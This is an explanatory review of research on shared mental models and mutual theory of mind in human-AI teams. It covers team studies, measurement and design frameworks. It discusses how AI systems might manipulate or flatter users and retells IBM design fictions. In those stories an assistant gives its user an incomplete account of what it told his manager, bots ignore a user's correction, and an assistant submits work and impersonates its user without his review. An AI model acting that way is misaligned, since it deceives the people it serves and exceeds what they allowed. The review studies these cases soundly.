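# Shared mental models and mutual theory of mind between people and AI systems

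## What mental models, theory of mind and two-way alignment mean

A person working with an AI system acts on an idea of what the system can do, and the system's output depends on whatever it represents about the person. One line of research in human-computer interaction and AI safety proposes that each should represent the other accurately and keep correcting that representation as they work. Researchers took the idea from studies of human teams, where the usual term is "shared mental model", and from psychology, which supplied the term "theory of mind". The idea is now also part of a broader view of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend and value) in which people and systems adjust to each other.

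Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant, a language model that can read and edit a project's files, to fix a web shop's refund calculation. This situation involves four mental models.

| Model | Example | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's model of the assistant | It writes sound standard code but cannot see the live customer database | She trusts a repair that fails on real orders |
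| The assistant's model of the programmer | She knows the programming language well and is new to this project | It explains syntax she learned years ago and skips the project's odd conventions |
| The programmer's model of the assistant's model of her | It still has yesterday's decision about partial refunds on record | She does not repeat the decision, and the new code contradicts it |
| The assistant's model of the programmer's model of it | She assumes that it runs the tests before it reports success | It reports success without running them and gives no warning |

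The last two rows are second-order models, that is, models of the other party's model of oneself.

### The basic terms

A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how something works, which the person uses to explain and predict it. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review by Andrews and colleagues, traces the theory to Johnson-Laird's work of the early 1980s. Mental models are simplifications, and a useful one can be badly inaccurate. For example, people press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to, and the habit works even though they have not understood the machine. A mental model also differs from knowledge of the current situation. Knowing that the refund test is failing is knowledge of the situation, whereas the programmer's mental model is the lasting knowledge she uses to guess why it is failing and what the assistant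 will do about it. Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly. They infer it from what people do or report, so every measurement of a mental model is itself a model made by the researcher.

Members of a team have a *shared mental model* when they understand their task and one another in compatible ways. A *human-AI team* is at least one person and one AI agent with interdependent tasks and a common goal, so the programmer and the assistant are a team. Early accounts described as many as four models for each member, covering the task, the equipment, the teammates and the way the team interacts. Later work usually reduces these to two. The *taskwork model* covers the job and its tools, such as how refunds work and what the test suite checks. The *teamwork model* covers the members' roles, skills and habits, such as who decides on changes to the database or how often the assistant should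 stop and ask.

*Similarity* is how far the members' models agree with each other, and *accuracy* is how far they agree with the facts or with an expert's model. In a questionnaire study, similarity might be the share of questions that two teammates answer identically, and accuracy the share that they answer correctly. Nancy Cooke, whose work on measuring team knowledge Andrews and colleagues rely on, warned that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". For some matters, similarity is enough. People in a corridor can pass on the right or the left as long as they agree, and the programmer and the assistant can use any file names they agree on. But refund rules have a right answer, so the two can agree on them and still be wrong. Researchers also measure *perceived mutual understanding*, the members' belief that they agree. The programmer who thinks the assistant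 has her decision on record would score high on this even if the two were working from different rules.

*Theory of mind* is the ability to infer another's beliefs, goals and knowledge, and to use them to predict behaviour. If Bob puts money in his pocket and Alice can see him do it, an observer with theory of mind concludes that Alice knows where the money is. Such inferences can nest, as when Bob works out that Alice knows and Alice works out that he has. Here, the term applies to machines only in a functional sense and implies nothing about experience. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "understands" to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces. *Mutual theory of mind* is the state in which a person and an AI system each model the other, including the other's model of them, and revise these models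 as they interact. Wang and Goel have developed it into a design framework.

A *user model* is whatever an AI system represents about a particular user. It may be held in a stored profile, in the context (the text a language model is processing), or in the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while producing its output). A user may be able to read the profile and scroll back through the conversation, but inspecting the activations requires special tools.

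### From team training to two-way alignment

Researchers first used the idea of shared mental models to study how teams train. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, argued that teammates with similar models of their task and of each other can predict what the others will need and do, which lets them act before being asked and coordinate better. Studies of human teams have largely supported this, including *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), which examined task-based and team-based models separately.

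Eleven years later, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) applied this reasoning to software agents in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They listed four requirements of joint work. Participants must agree, often tacitly, to work together; they must be able to predict one another; they must be able to redirect one another; and they must maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge and assumptions they share. On this account, prediction has to run both ways. An agent should model what its human partners intend and whether they are in difficulty, and the people need a model of the agent as a participant in the work. People often guess what a colleague is thinking by consulting their own thinking, but Klein and colleagues expected this to fail with machines. They cited airline pilots who wondered what a highly automated flight system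 was doing, why, and what it would do next.

The same essay raises a still-relevant objection to the whole programme. An agent that adapts more may be harder to predict, and the more a system adjusts to its operator's style, the more reluctant the operator may become to adjust to the system. Suppose the coding assistant registers that the programmer is experienced and drops its routine warnings. She now cannot tell whether a missing warning means that there is no risk or that the assistant's user model classes her as someone who already knows about it. Improving the assistant's model of her has made her model of the assistant worse. Klein and colleagues raised this as a possibility for designers to consider, but did not measure it.

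The step from teamwork to alignment came with Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, who reviewed over 400 papers, published between 2019 and January 2024, on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. Their complaint was that alignment research often treats its subject as static and one-way: people have objectives, and developers make the system match them. People's values and habits change as they use AI, however, so a match that held at release may not last. *Bidirectional alignment* is the authors' name for a framework with two directions:

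- *aligning AI to humans*, which means building human specifications into the training, steering and customisation of AI systems;
- *aligning humans to AI*, which means helping people to understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to AI systems.

*Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), a workshop proposal by a partly overlapping group, describes the two as one continuous process in which people and systems adapt to each other. It reports more than 100 submissions to a 2025 workshop on the theme, which is a sign of interest but little evidence of whether the approach works.

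Aligning humans to AI is the more contentious half of bidirectional alignment, and the wording can make readers suspicious. The definition includes both critique and adaptation. A programmer who has learned where the assistant's refund code tends to break has adapted to the assistant, but so has one who has stopped checking the code because checking is tedious. The definition alone does not distinguish between them. Accurate mutual modelling, a narrower requirement than bidirectional alignment, does, because only the first programmer has a more accurate model of the assistant than before.

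The framework also leaves open what the assistant should model. Shen and colleagues consider six possible goals for alignment (instructions, expressed intentions, preferences revealed by behaviour, informed desires, interests and values) and choose values. The choice of goal changes what a user model should capture. The programmer's clicks may reveal a preference for short, confident answers, but she might want something different if she knew how often the confident answers were wrong. Shen and colleagues also warn that relying on revealed preferences is risky because people can prefer things that harm them.

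### What a person and a machine can share

Andrews and colleagues define a shared mental model by the predictions it produces. As teammates work together, their models converge until each makes equivalent predictions about the task and about the other, and the shared mental model consists of the parts of the two models that produce those predictions. A person's memories and a language model's activations can meet this definition even though they have no common format and so cannot be similar in the way two copies of a document are. If a programmer expects a change to break the monthly report because she remembers an outage, and an AI assistant flags the same report because a search turned up a dependency, they share the parts of their models that produce this prediction, although almost nothing in the content is the same.

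This view builds on *Shared mental models* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen, 2011), whose analysis was meant to treat human and artificial teammates interchangeably. The paper defined sharing by comparing the answers two models produce to the same questions, without considering accuracy. This definition works less well for machines than for people because much of an AI system's behaviour is fixed by design, and the person cannot negotiate a convention with it on those points. For example, if the assistant has no access to the live database, the programmer can hold only one correct expectation about that access, so the accuracy of her model is what matters.

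The two parties also don't need to know all the same things. Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk proposed context-dependent criteria for how much knowledge a team should share, which knowledge, and among whom. Lindley and colleagues hold that participants may know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand the differences well enough to coordinate. They add that giving both sides the same documents does not produce a shared model. They cite a 2026 finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that context files, which give an agent background on a project, raised computing costs and did not generally improve task success.

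"Compatible" is still loosely defined. Strauss (2022), in a thesis on team cognition, found that imprecise definition had held back work on the compatibility of teammates' representations. Measurement has also lagged. When Andrews and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, they knew of no study that had measured both the human and the AI members of a team, and of no formulation of human-AI shared mental models with a quantitative link to better performance. Several systems that their makers described as having a shared mental model contained only the machine's representation of its human partner, which nobody had compared with what the partner actually knew. Measurement was difficult partly because most AI systems at the time could not answer a questionnaire. Language models can, but their answers may not match whatever governs their behaviour.

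### Persuasion and manipulation

The discussion so far assumes that the assistant uses its model of the programmer to help her, but it could also use that model to steer her. Judging such cases requires distinguishing manipulation from ordinary persuasion. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found no consensus definition of manipulation and organised the existing definitions around four tests.

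A system has an *incentive* to change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. One way to check for an incentive is to draw a causal diagram of the training set-up and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person's state. Such a path exists if developers train a coding assistant on users' ratings, because the assistant's reply affects the programmer's confidence in the code, which affects her rating. A system that optimises over many steps has more opportunity to gain this way, since it can change a person gradually. An incentive alone is weak evidence that a system will try to change people, because training may never lead it to act on the incentive.

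A system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues review one proposal under which an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had an alternative, and could not have done better according to its own world model and utility function. This is hard to apply to a language model, which has no world model or utility function that anyone can read off directly. As a legal workaround, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intention from the designers, the product or the user, or looking to the system's foreseeable effects, much as negligence law does.

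*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who is aware of the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, and someone who is aware of it but does not assent is being coerced. Someone who is being manipulated is typically unaware of it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object to tying manipulation so closely to covertness, because a guilt trip is manipulative and often quite visible. The objection seems right, and it applies to AI systems. If the assistant's user model includes the fact that the programmer hates to hold up her colleagues, the assistant might remark that the whole team is waiting for her approval. Nothing is hidden in the wording, but she may not know why she got that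 remark rather than another.

The *harm* test is whether the person would have been better off without the influence. Applying it requires guessing how they would have changed anyway and judging which changes are bad. Without the test, however, it is hard to separate harmful influence from useful influence. A tutoring program that orders exercises so that pupils learn faster, for example, is designed to change what they believe and is useful only if it does.

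No single test determines whether influence is manipulative. Even true statements can manipulate, as when someone talks a person out of a flight by telling them about real plane crashes. In most of these cases, *manipulation* can be defined as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, typically covertly and against their interests. *Sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, overlaps with manipulation but need not involve planning. Carroll and colleagues argue that unconstrained training on human approval probably rewards winning that approval by any means available. They also observe that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so. A detailed model of the user presumably makes such influence easier.

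### Three claims to test

The case for mutual models depends on three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- *Accurate mutual models improve joint work.* Teams with better models may do better for some other reason, such as experience, so the most telling studies are those that change what one party knows about the other and then measure the result.
- *Machines can hold useful models of people.* A user model has to predict what this particular person believes, wants or will do, and it has to beat a guess about the average user. It also has to affect what the system does, since a correct answer on a test is worth little to the programmer if the assistant's next edit ignores it.
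- *Such models serve the people modelled.* Here the measure has to be the person's interests, and their approval is a poor substitute. An assistant might predict the programmer well, finish the refund repair sooner because of it, and draw on the same knowledge to get her approval for code that she would have rejected on a careful reading.

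## Studies of human teams

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether human teams work better when their members' mental models match. In a typical study, they score how similar or accurate each team's models are and check whether teams with higher scores coordinate and perform better. Most of the results are therefore correlations, which do not establish cause.

### How researchers measure sharedness

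DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, divide measurement into three steps: drawing out the content of each member's model, representing how that content is organised, and reducing the members' models to one score for the team. Researchers often start with a list of concepts from the team's work. Each member, working alone, rates how closely related every pair of concepts is, often from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). Members don't have to describe their mental models in words, which most people would find hard.

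Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, maintain a web shop together. The person who designed the shop serves as the expert, and all three rate the same pairs.

| Pair of concepts | Ana | Ben | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund code and stock count | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Stock count and monthly report | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Refund code and monthly report | 1 | 3 | 7 |

One way to compare two sets of ratings is to correlate them. A correlation of 1.0 means the two sets rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 means no such relationship, and −1.0 means one rises exactly as the other falls. Ana's ratings differ from her own average by 3, 0 and −3, and Ben's differ from his by 2, 0 and −2. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding up the products gives 12. The squares of the differences add up to 18 for Ana and 8 for Ben. Dividing 12 by √(18 × 8), which is also 12, gives a correlation of 1.0.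 The expert's differences are −3, 0 and 3, so the expert's ratings correlate at −1.0 with both Ana's and Ben's.

Ana and Ben therefore have perfect similarity and the lowest accuracy the measure allows. If they change the refund code, both will think to check the stock count but won't look at the monthly report, so they will work together smoothly but miss the same fault.

Another method uses a program called Pathfinder to turn each person's ratings into a network. As Lim and Klein (2006) explain in *Team mental models and team performance*, the program treats closely related concepts as a short distance apart and keeps the direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts is shorter. If distance is 8 minus the rating, then in Ben's ratings the refund code is 1 from the stock count and 5 from the monthly report, and the stock count is 3 from the report. The route from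 refund code to report through the stock count has a length of 4, which is shorter than the direct link of 5, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. It drops the same link for Ana, but for the expert it drops the link between refund code and stock count.

The similarity of two networks is X/(T − X), where X is the number of links they share and T is the number of links in one plus the number in the other. Ana and Ben have the same two links, so their score is 2/(4 − 2) = 1. Ana and the expert share one link, so their score is 1/(4 − 1) = 0.33. Their ratings had a correlation of −1.0, but their Pathfinder score is positive because it cannot fall below zero and three concepts leave the networks little room to differ. The choice of method matters less with a longer list of concepts. When Lim and Klein scored 74 pairs of soldiers by both methods, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.88.

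The method researchers use to draw out the content makes a larger difference. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus analyzed 23 studies with 1,511 teams to see how similarity relates to *team process*, meaning what members do together, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up. The correlation was 0.27 in studies that used ratings of relatedness, 0.17 in those that used concept maps or card sorting, and −0.05 in those that used questionnaires. It was 0.31 in studies that scored structure with Pathfinder and 0.05 in studies that did not represent structure. Some of these groups are small (the Pathfinder figure comes from three studies with 116 teams), and similarity was related to performance whichever method the researchers used. Still, the pattern makes sense, because two people can give the same answers about a task but connect the facts differently, and they use those connections to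 decide what to do next.

Lim and Klein acknowledge two limits of relatedness ratings. The researchers choose the concepts, so they can miss something that matters to one member but that another has never thought about. A rating also does not capture cause and effect. Ana's 7 for refund code and stock count does not show which one she thinks changes the other.

### Student pilots and soldiers

For *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, John Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. The students separately rated pairs of concepts, once for the task and once for the team. Teams whose members had more similar models of either kind later showed better team process, and teams with better process performed better. Similarity affected performance only through process, a pattern statisticians call full mediation.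 The companion analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus includes one study of 56 teams, probably this one, with a correlation of only 0.17 between similarity and process, though that figure may average several measures.

Five years later, Mathieu, Heffner and Goodwin (2005), in *Scaling The Quality Of Teammates' Mental Models*, ran a similar laboratory study with 70 teams and also measured the quality of members' mental models. Because experts can disagree about a task and still all do it well, the researchers compared members' models with those of several experts instead of assuming a single correct model. According to Lim and Klein's summary, teams with similar taskwork models tended to have better process and performance, but teams with similar teamwork models did not. Quality alone predicted neither process nor performance. Teams did best when their members shared a high-quality teamwork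 model, and process accounted for only part of this effect.

Lim and Klein studied teams outside the laboratory, using 71 combat teams in the Singapore army. The army had randomly assigned seven or eight recruits to each team and given all the teams the same training. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier rated 91 pairs of statements about taskwork and another 91 about teamwork. Three army captains rated the same pairs, and their averaged models served as the standard for accuracy. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams' efficiency and the quality of their work during a day on a jungle course, where tasks included laying an ambush, reacting to one and evacuating casualties.

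| Measure of the team's models | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Taskwork similarity | 0.29 |
| Teamwork similarity | 0.21 |
| Taskwork accuracy | 0.42 |
| Teamwork accuracy | 0.23 |

Taskwork accuracy, the best of the four predictors, accounts for about 18% of the differences in performance between teams (the square of its correlation with performance). After allowing for differences between the three battalions, taskwork similarity and accuracy together explained 19% of the variation in performance, and teamwork similarity and accuracy together explained 10%.

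Lim and Klein expected similarity to help more in teams with accurate models, since a team that agrees on the wrong priorities should do badly. They found no sign of this, which conflicts with what Mathieu and colleagues reported for teamwork models. Their result is weak evidence against the effect, because 71 teams are few for detecting it and the teams with similar models were mostly the teams with accurate ones (similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.57 for taskwork and 0.53 for teamwork). Studies also disagree on whether accuracy predicts performance. Lim and Klein cite one earlier experiment in which it did and another in which it did not.

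The figures for teamwork deserve extra caution. The captains' models had an average similarity of 0.71 for taskwork but only 0.59 for teamwork, so the standard for judging teamwork was less settled. The captains and the assessors also belonged to the same army, so a team may have scored well with both partly because its members had absorbed the army's idea of a good team.

None of these designs can rule out that good teams develop shared models because they are good teams. Peterson, Mitchell and colleagues (2000), in *Collective Efficacy and Aspects of Shared Mental Models as Predictors of Performance*, followed project groups through a semester and found some evidence for this. Groups that believed in their own ability early on had more similar and more accurate models later, but early similarity and accuracy did not predict later confidence. Groups with more shared models late in the semester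 got higher grades, but so did confident groups, and the researchers found no team process that explained either link.

### The pooled results

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies with 3,738 teams in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010). They included both shared mental models and *transactive memory*, in which members divide knowledge among themselves and know who knows what. If Ana knows the payment system, Ben knows the database, and each knows when to ask the other, they have a transactive memory system even though their knowledge barely overlaps.

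Across all the studies, team cognition correlated at 0.43 with process and at 0.38 with performance. Both figures are corrected upward for measurement error. The correlation with performance was 0.31 where the original studies used objective measures, such as targets destroyed, and 0.44 where they used ratings of the team. Raters may give credit to teams whose members only appear to understand one another, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

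*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, updated the analysis in 2017 with 128 studies. The overall results barely changed, but one comparison reversed.

| Type of team cognition | Process, 2010 | Process, 2017 | Performance, 2010 | Performance, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Similar or accurate models | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
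| Transactive memory | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

In the 2010 analysis, transactive memory had the stronger link with performance. In the 2017 analysis, similar or accurate models did, though transactive memory still had the stronger link with process. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that work has become more specialised and dispersed, so teams depend more on a common understanding of the problem. This is a guess made after seeing the result, and the 2017 database still contained the older studies. They also concede that the comparison may reflect how researchers usually measure each type. The article puts the database at 4,943 teams but bases its estimate for performance on 7,775, an unresolved discrepancy. The ranking reversed when the number of studies doubled, so it could reverse again. The safer conclusion is that both types of knowledge are associated with better performance,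 and that neither clearly has the stronger link.

The 2010 analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that similar or accurate models correlated less strongly with performance in action teams, such as military units and operating-room staff, than in other teams. The correlation was 0.25 in action teams, 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.52 in project teams, though the last figure comes from just three studies with 100 teams. This is unexpected because the theory began with expert crews who coordinate almost without speaking. The results give no reason to think that shared models matter only where people have no time to talk.

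Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, used 107 studies covering 7,778 teams to examine which teams benefit most from shared cognition. They expected it to matter more in teams with fewer other things holding them together. As predicted, the correlation between shared cognition and performance was higher in teams that relied heavily on outsiders (0.41) than in teams that did not (0.32), and higher in teams without a clear chain of command (0.35) than in teams with one (0.28). The results for dispersion contradicted their prediction. The correlation was 0.36 for teams that worked at the same time and 0.22 for teams whose members worked at different times. It was 0.35 for teams in one place, 0.27 for scattered teams, and 0.23 for teams that shared a location but communicated through technology.

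When Niler and colleagues accounted for how the original studies had measured cognition, only the two dispersion effects remained statistically significant. Both rest on few studies of dispersed teams, six in which members worked at different times and three in which they worked in different places. How long a team had been together made no reliable difference, with a correlation of 0.31 in teams a few hours old and 0.30 in teams at least a year old.

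### Making models more alike

The meta-analyses do not separate out experiments that tried to make members' models more similar. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus report a correlation between similarity and performance of 0.35 in experiments and 0.36 in other studies, and they conclude that the two designs give comparable estimates. But a study counts as an experiment if the researchers manipulated any variable, such as workload or leadership, even if they only measured similarity, so the close match between the two figures is little evidence of whether similarity causes better performance.

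In cross-training, team members learn one another's jobs by hearing them explained, watching them or doing them for a while. Marks, Sabella and colleagues tested this in two laboratory experiments with simulated military tasks, reported in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (2002). Cross-training made members' models of how the team should interact more alike. Members of teams with more similar models coordinated and backed each other up better, and this was associated with better team performance. Roboticists have since adapted the method for teams of one person and one robot.

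In an earlier experiment, Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) gave some teams in a simulated tank battle a briefing from their leader or training in how to interact. Both affected the members' mental models, and the models predicted performance better in an unfamiliar situation than in a routine one. The theory would predict this difference, since teams can handle a routine situation by habit.

Planning seems to have a similar effect. In *Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance* (1999), Stout, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues found that teams that planned well had more similar models and communicated more efficiently when the workload rose, with members telling each other what they needed to know before anyone asked. But teams that plan well may also be better in other respects, so the finding is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that randomly assigns training.

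Randomly assigning teams to cross-training can show that the training improves performance, but not that similar mental models cause the improvement, because cross-training changes several things at once. A navigator who spends an hour as the pilot learns more about what the pilot expects, but she also learns some flying and may have more sympathy when the pilot is slow to reply. Any of these could help the team. Researchers randomly assign the training but only measure the resulting similarity, so the link between similarity and performance is still a correlation, even within an experiment. The same problem affects an older observation, recounted by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, that people who train together outperform teams of people who trained separately. Moreland and colleagues attributed this to transactive memory, but people who train together also get used to one another, which might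 also explain it.

These studies support the claim that teaching people about each other's work tends to help, but they give less support to the claim that it helps by making their mental models more similar.

### Is team cognition in the heads or in the interaction?

Nancy Cooke and colleagues object to the approach of comparing what members know. In *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), they argue that team cognition is an activity between people, that researchers should study it at the level of the team, and that it cannot be separated from its context. Much of their work uses three-person crews who fly a simulated drone. The navigator, the pilot and the photographer each have different information, and a good photograph depends on that information reaching the person who needs it in time. Researchers can learn little about whether that will happen by averaging the similarity of the three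 members' ratings before the flight. On this view, they should study the messages that pass between members and how the pattern of messages changes when something goes wrong.

The objection is especially persuasive against similarity scores. These scores rise with overlap, so a specialist's extra knowledge lowers them, even though that knowledge is why the team has a specialist. The full mediation in the flight-combat study also fits Cooke's position, since similarity affected performance there only through what the pairs did together.

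Defenders of shared mental models can answer that their theory predicts mediation. If similar models help people anticipate one another, they should improve coordination. Defenders can also point to the regressions in the meta-analyses. In the 2010 analysis, team process and cohesion (members' attachment to the team) together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. In the 2017 update by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, the figure rose from 11.7% to 16.7%. If only interaction mattered, measures of what members know should add nothing once process is included. Another reply is that the soldiers' ratings in the Singapore study predicted performance three weeks later, on tasks such as reacting to an ambush that leave little time for discussion.

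The regressions are less decisive than they look because they combine correlations from different sets of studies, several of them taken from earlier meta-analyses by other researchers. If the measures of process are crude, the extra five to seven percentage points may reflect interaction that those measures missed.

The two sides may well be describing parts of one loop. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote a review by Kozlowski and Ilgen: "Process begets structure, which in turn guides process." *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships*, a study of simulated construction planning, found that good process improved performance more in teams whose members had similar teamwork models. If that holds generally, teaching people what their teammates know and letting them practise together should each make the other more useful. The disagreement still matters for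 measurement, because a questionnaire given before the work and a record of the work itself can produce different rankings of the same teams.

### What could carry over to a machine teammate

All of this evidence comes from teams of people, so applying it to a person and an AI system requires inference. The inference is strongest where a result depends only on correct expectations. Taskwork accuracy predicted the soldiers' performance better than anything else Lim and Klein measured, and it doesn't require a human teammate. A programmer who knows which parts of the shop a refund affects will give better instructions and catch more errors, whether a colleague or an AI assistant writes the code. Transactive memory should also carry over, as far as it consists of knowing what the other party knows.

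Similarity is a less promising target, because part of its value may come from people's habit of guessing a colleague's thinking from their own, which Klein and colleagues described. The Singapore recruits were all men between 18 and 23 with the same training, so such guesses had a fair chance of being right. A language model can give the same ratings as its user on all 91 pairs without sharing the background that makes these guesses reliable.

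Many of the teamwork measures also assume human teammates. Lim and Klein asked soldiers about statements such as "Team members treat each other as friends", as well as statements about personality and family. Awareness of each other's abilities and backing each other up have obvious counterparts in work with an AI system, but friendship and family do not. A correlation based on the whole list cannot show which statements produced it, so the figures of 0.21 and 0.23 for teamwork models are weak evidence about a team that includes a machine. The finding that confident groups later develop better models is also hard to apply to such a team, because people who believe in their group may try harder and listen more, and there is no reason to expect a similar effect in software.

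The loop between process and structure depends on both parties learning from the work. Human teammates do this without being asked. An AI system whose weights stay fixed during use can retain a lesson only in its context or in a stored profile, and a software update may change habits of the system that its user has spent months learning. Cross-training is also less symmetrical with an AI system. The programmer can watch the assistant work and read about its limits, but she cannot take its place and experience the job with only the files it can see.

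An experimenter can change what a software agent represents about its partner, hold the rest of the program constant, and compare the results. This isn't possible with human teammates, because giving someone a more accurate model of a colleague also affects their skill, mood or effort.

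## Mutual theory of mind as a framework for design

Designers of an AI system that models its user have to decide what the system should represent, how the user can find out what it represents, and what should happen when the representation is wrong. Wang and Goel (2024) offer a framework for these decisions in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*. Several later papers build on it, including one by critics of the idea that machines have a theory of mind.

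### How a misunderstanding arises and ends

The framework has three elements. An *interpretation* is one party's picture of what the other has in mind, which can include the other's picture of it. *Feedback* is whatever a party says or does on the basis of its interpretation. *Mutuality* means that each party's feedback shapes the other's interpretation, so neither picture develops independently. Wang and Goel follow these elements through three stages:

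- *construction*, in which the AI system interprets what the user has said or done and responds accordingly;
- *recognition*, in which the user works out from the response how the system has interpreted them, and forms a view of what the system can do;
- *revision*, in which the user reacts, and the system updates its interpretation and lets the user know.

The programmer knows her language well but is new to the web shop's code. She asks the assistant, "How do refunds work here?" Because the question is short and basic, the assistant wrongly infers that she is a beginner and explains what a function is before it mentions refunds. The assistant forms this interpretation of her in the construction stage.

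In the recognition stage, she reads the reply and sees that the assistant takes her for a beginner. She may also conclude, for example, that it can give only textbook answers. In the revision stage, she replies that she knows the language and needs this project's rules for partial refunds. The assistant corrects its user model, answers the question, and adds that it will leave out the basics from now on. Wang and Goel consider this last statement crucial. Without it, she can't tell whether the assistant has changed its view of her or has just answered one question differently.

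The cycle can also make the misunderstanding worse. If she decides the assistant can handle only simple requests, she may break her work into small, basic questions, which would seem to confirm the assistant's inference that she is a beginner. Wang and Goel describe both halves of this loop. People give simpler commands to a chatbot they think cannot follow complex language, and a chatbot gives simpler replies when it interprets the user's needs as simple.

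All three stages follow the AI system's model of the user. The user's model of the system also changes along the way, but no stage checks it, which is a strange gap in a framework about mutual understanding. The programmer, for example, could get her refund rules and still believe that the assistant gives only textbook answers.

Revision also depends on users objecting when the system gets them wrong, and they may not. Wang and Goel interviewed 20 students and surveyed another 198 about personality descriptions that an AI agent had supposedly inferred from their self-introductions. The researchers had written the descriptions and made some deliberately wrong. Some of the interviewed students found truth in a wrong description, some blamed themselves for it, and others forgave the AI. Feedback from such users would leave the error in place or even reinforce it. Personality is a vague subject,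 though, and a programmer would probably object more readily to an unwanted lesson on functions.

Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding*, list what "mutual" adds to an ordinary theory of mind. The person should understand what the AI agent knows about them, the agent should represent the person's mental model of it, and both should be able to update their models through interaction. The second requirement helps close the gap in the three stages. An assistant that represented the programmer's low opinion of it could correct that opinion by offering to read the refund code.

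### Three stories about office assistants

Weisz and colleagues at IBM explored these requirements through *design fiction*, in which researchers write stories about a technology to examine its consequences before it exists or is widely used.

In "ALways Happy to Help", a developer called Brian has 297 unread chat messages and a demanding manager. He gives a new assistant, Al, access to his inbox, files, calendar and the company's production code. Al answers messages while Brian works and explains marketing jargon in a meeting it knows he is struggling to follow. When he gets stuck on a bug, Al brings in a colleague it knows wants to mentor someone.

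Weisz and colleagues present this as the utopian story, but one exchange in it is troubling. Brian's manager asks how fast his team is working, and he has Al tell her 35 to 40 points a week. When she asks whether that is a lot, Al tells her that the team used to average 60 to 65, and she wonders whether they are all slacking off. Al later tells Brian only that she had a question and that it gave her the information she needed. Al had modelled her confusion correctly and told her the truth, but its answer worked against Brian, whom it was supposed to help.

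In "Referral Roulette", Kelly, an employee, wants help with a request for a colleague to join a programme called First Market Leverage, or FML. A chain of human-resources bots, each with its own user model, handles the request and passes on only part of the information. One bot connects FML with disability leave, apparently because it takes the letters to mean family and medical leave. Kelly objects, but the bot approves the leave anyway, and a security bot orders Kelly out of the building within 30 minutes. Kelly recognised the misunderstanding and gave clear feedback, so the failure was that the bot did not revise its user model. Kelly also expected a single service and could not see where one bot handed over to the next.

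In "Aim High, Stuart", an assistant's model of Stuart's programming is accurate enough to predict how he would finish a piece of code. When he is late back from the doctor, the assistant finishes the code, submits it and, posing as him, tells his manager, although it knows that he prefers to review its work first. Stuart is frightened, then sees an opportunity and ends up with sixteen extra jobs that the assistant largely does for him. The scheme collapses after he accepts a post as a vice president of product management, a field in which neither of them has any training. Stuart's model of the assistant's abilities was inaccurate, and his employers did not know that they were dealing with a machine.

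Stories like these can reveal requirements that a diagram of two parties leaves out. Stuart's story draws attention to the coworkers on the other end of the conversation, and Weisz and colleagues conclude that people may need a sign when an AI agent is acting for someone. They also suggest that users may need to know when the agent learns something new about them, and to be able to query and correct its model of them. Weisz and colleagues list higher productivity and stronger social connections among the possible benefits of mutual theory of mind, but their only support is that Brian's life improves in his story. Because writers decide how a story ends, these stories can't establish how often any of these outcomes would happen.

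### Prediction, perception and common ground

Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues explain in *Bridging the Gap* that researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction mean different things by theory of mind. In machine learning, it usually means the ability to predict what others will do. Researchers test for it with questions about characters in a story, or build it with methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers someone's goals from their actions. The resulting model may be unreadable to the person it describes. Human-computer interaction researchers have instead mostly studied what users think a system knows, how they expect it to behave and whether they trust it.

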